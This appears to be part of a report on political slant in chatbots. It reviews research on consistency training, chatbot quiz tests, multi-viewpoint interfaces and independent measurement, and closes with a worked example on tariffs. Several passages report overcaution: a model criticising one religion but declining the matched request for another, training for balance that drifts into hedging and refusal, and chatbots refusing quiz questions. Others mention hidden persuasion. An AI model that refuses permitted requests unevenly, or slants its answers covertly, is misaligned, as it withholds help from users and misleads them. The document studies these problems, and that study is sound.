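Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, study a kind of slant that can be present even when a chatbot seems neutral. They gave models the same request about matched subjects from opposing sides of politics. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a detailed critique under ten headings. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered criticisms of particular laws, practices and movements. Neither answer takes an open political position, and a user who read only one would have little reason to suspect unequal treatment.

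Phan and colleagues scored models on how similar their tone and framing were across each pair of requests, and on how directly they helped with each request. They say that training for balanced framing alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusal, while training for helpfulness alone pushes it to adopt whatever slant the request contains. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, for both, its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing and 76.3% for helpfulness.

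Training a model to seem neutral could also encourage hedging, because cautious wording is an easy way to seem fair. The results suggest that developers can limit this problem by also rewarding useful content. But LLM graders produced these scores, so they don't show that users would find the trained model fairer. Some pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, may also deserve different criticism, in which case perfectly consistent answers would be misleading.

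A developer could check whether its users' ratings rise along with accuracy and even-handedness. If only the ratings rise, the extra trust is unwarranted.

### What the alternatives offer and cost

Developers and outside groups have several other ways to deal with political slant, and many of them can be combined:

| Alternative | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both-sides default | Users meet arguments they might otherwise miss | Longer answers, and false balance when the evidence favours one side |
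| Declining to give opinions | The company doesn't tell millions of people what to think | Users who want advice get none, and the choice of facts can still be slanted |
| User-chosen political settings | Users know which perspective they are getting | Users may never hear the other side, and someone has to write each perspective |
| Several competing models | No single company sets the terms for everyone | Echo chambers, and brands that don't match the answers |
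| Interfaces that show several viewpoints | Users can compare arguments directly | More to read, and pressure to conform if the set is unbalanced |
| Published values and tests | Outsiders can compare a company's answers with its promises | Few users will read them, and disclosure doesn't remove a slant |
| Independent measurement | Companies can't pick a test they know they will pass | Testers must choose a definition of slant, and may miss personalised answers |

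Declining to give opinions works only if the chatbot keeps declining when users press it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes. If a chatbot refused to answer, the researchers told it to choose one of the options, up to five times. Most answered after one or two reminders. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than the previous version.

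Hall built a simple app for political settings that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of ideological perspectives. He prefers this to personalising answers without telling users, because the user knowingly chooses a perspective. To avoid caricatures, he suggests that companies ask political groups to help write the perspectives. It is unclear how many people would open the menu, and Hall acknowledges that it wouldn't solve the problem if few did.

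Competing models would give people a similar choice. Rozado warns that if all models share a slant, the public may split into people who trust AI and people who think it is manipulating them. He also warns that if models differ politically, people may choose the ones that reinforce what they already believe.

People who choose a chatbot for its politics may not get those politics, either. In the Brookings test, Gab's Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, but when researchers repeated the questions, its answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored on the left. In Schaul's later test for the Washington Post, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones, so its conservative results on the quizzes didn't carry over to open questions.

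Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue that chatbots should show several viewpoints at once, because a single polished answer looks complete and discourages people from questioning it. Their design shows replies from characters such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker side by side. However, an experiment they review found that several AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. Several characters who mostly agreed could therefore be more persuasive than one slanted chatbot. The paper is a review of other research, and its own design has yet to be tested.

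Publishing values and tests would answer Budak's request that companies be clear about what they build into their models. Ceron and colleagues also want developers to document the political make-up of their training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They don't call for equal amounts of data from each side. Brookings criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for saying too little about their bias tests. This criticism seems more justified for OpenAI, since Anthropic released its test for others to use.

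Hall, a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, wants outside organisations to verify companies' claims about their models, but not to impose one view of what counts as truth. *NewsBench* (2026) measures neutrality another way, without relying on companies' standards or readers' impressions. Experts wrote editorial rules based on norms from journalism, government and political institutions, and LLM graders apply them. The rules for judging an answer's lean cover such things as accepting a loaded premise or refusing requests from only one side. The researchers don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

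Velez and colleagues think outside testers could detect hidden persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. At the rate in their experiment, a tester who sampled 100 ordinary conversations would find three or four that mentioned basic income. But a slant that appeared only for certain users would be harder to find.

### A question about tariffs

Suppose a user asks whether other countries pay for US tariffs and whether the United States should impose more of them. The first question is mainly factual. American importers pay the tariffs to the government, and economists generally find that American businesses and consumers bear most of the cost. Trump has often said that other countries pay. The second question also involves values, such as how much more people should pay for goods to protect factory jobs.

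A model trained only on users' perceptions of neutrality could be wrong about who pays for tariffs. Republicans might once have rated an accurate answer as neutral but might now rate it as left-wing, because their party has since turned toward tariffs. If the developer adjusted the model to follow their ratings, its answer would change even though the evidence had not.

A chatbot that presents both sides by default should give the relevant facts before the arguments. If a user asks about steel tariffs, it should first state who bears most of the cost, and then give the best case for and against paying it. Supporters could argue that the country needs its own steel industry in a war, while opponents could argue that higher prices hurt poorer families most. It would be careless to report only that supporters think foreigners pay and critics think Americans do. Putting the evidence only in the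 critics' paragraph would be little better, because the evidence would then look like a partisan claim.

If users can choose a chatbot's political perspective, someone who picks a pro-tariff one could fairly get an answer that gives more weight to national security and factory towns. But its account of who bears the cost of tariffs should stay the same. A developer could enforce this by writing the factual part once and letting the chosen perspective affect only the argument that follows. Otherwise, two users could come away with different facts as well as different opinions, each thinking they had only chosen a point of view.

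Publishing its values and tests would let others challenge the developer's judgement. The developer could state that it treats the question of who pays for tariffs as largely settled and the question of whether to impose more of them as open. It would then ask the chatbot both questions, worded as a supporter and as an opponent would word them, and check that the evidence stayed the same and that each side got an equally good case. A critic with better evidence could dispute whether a question is settled or open. Some supporters of tariffs would still think the chatbot biased, and the developer would have to accept that or change an answer it believed to be correct.
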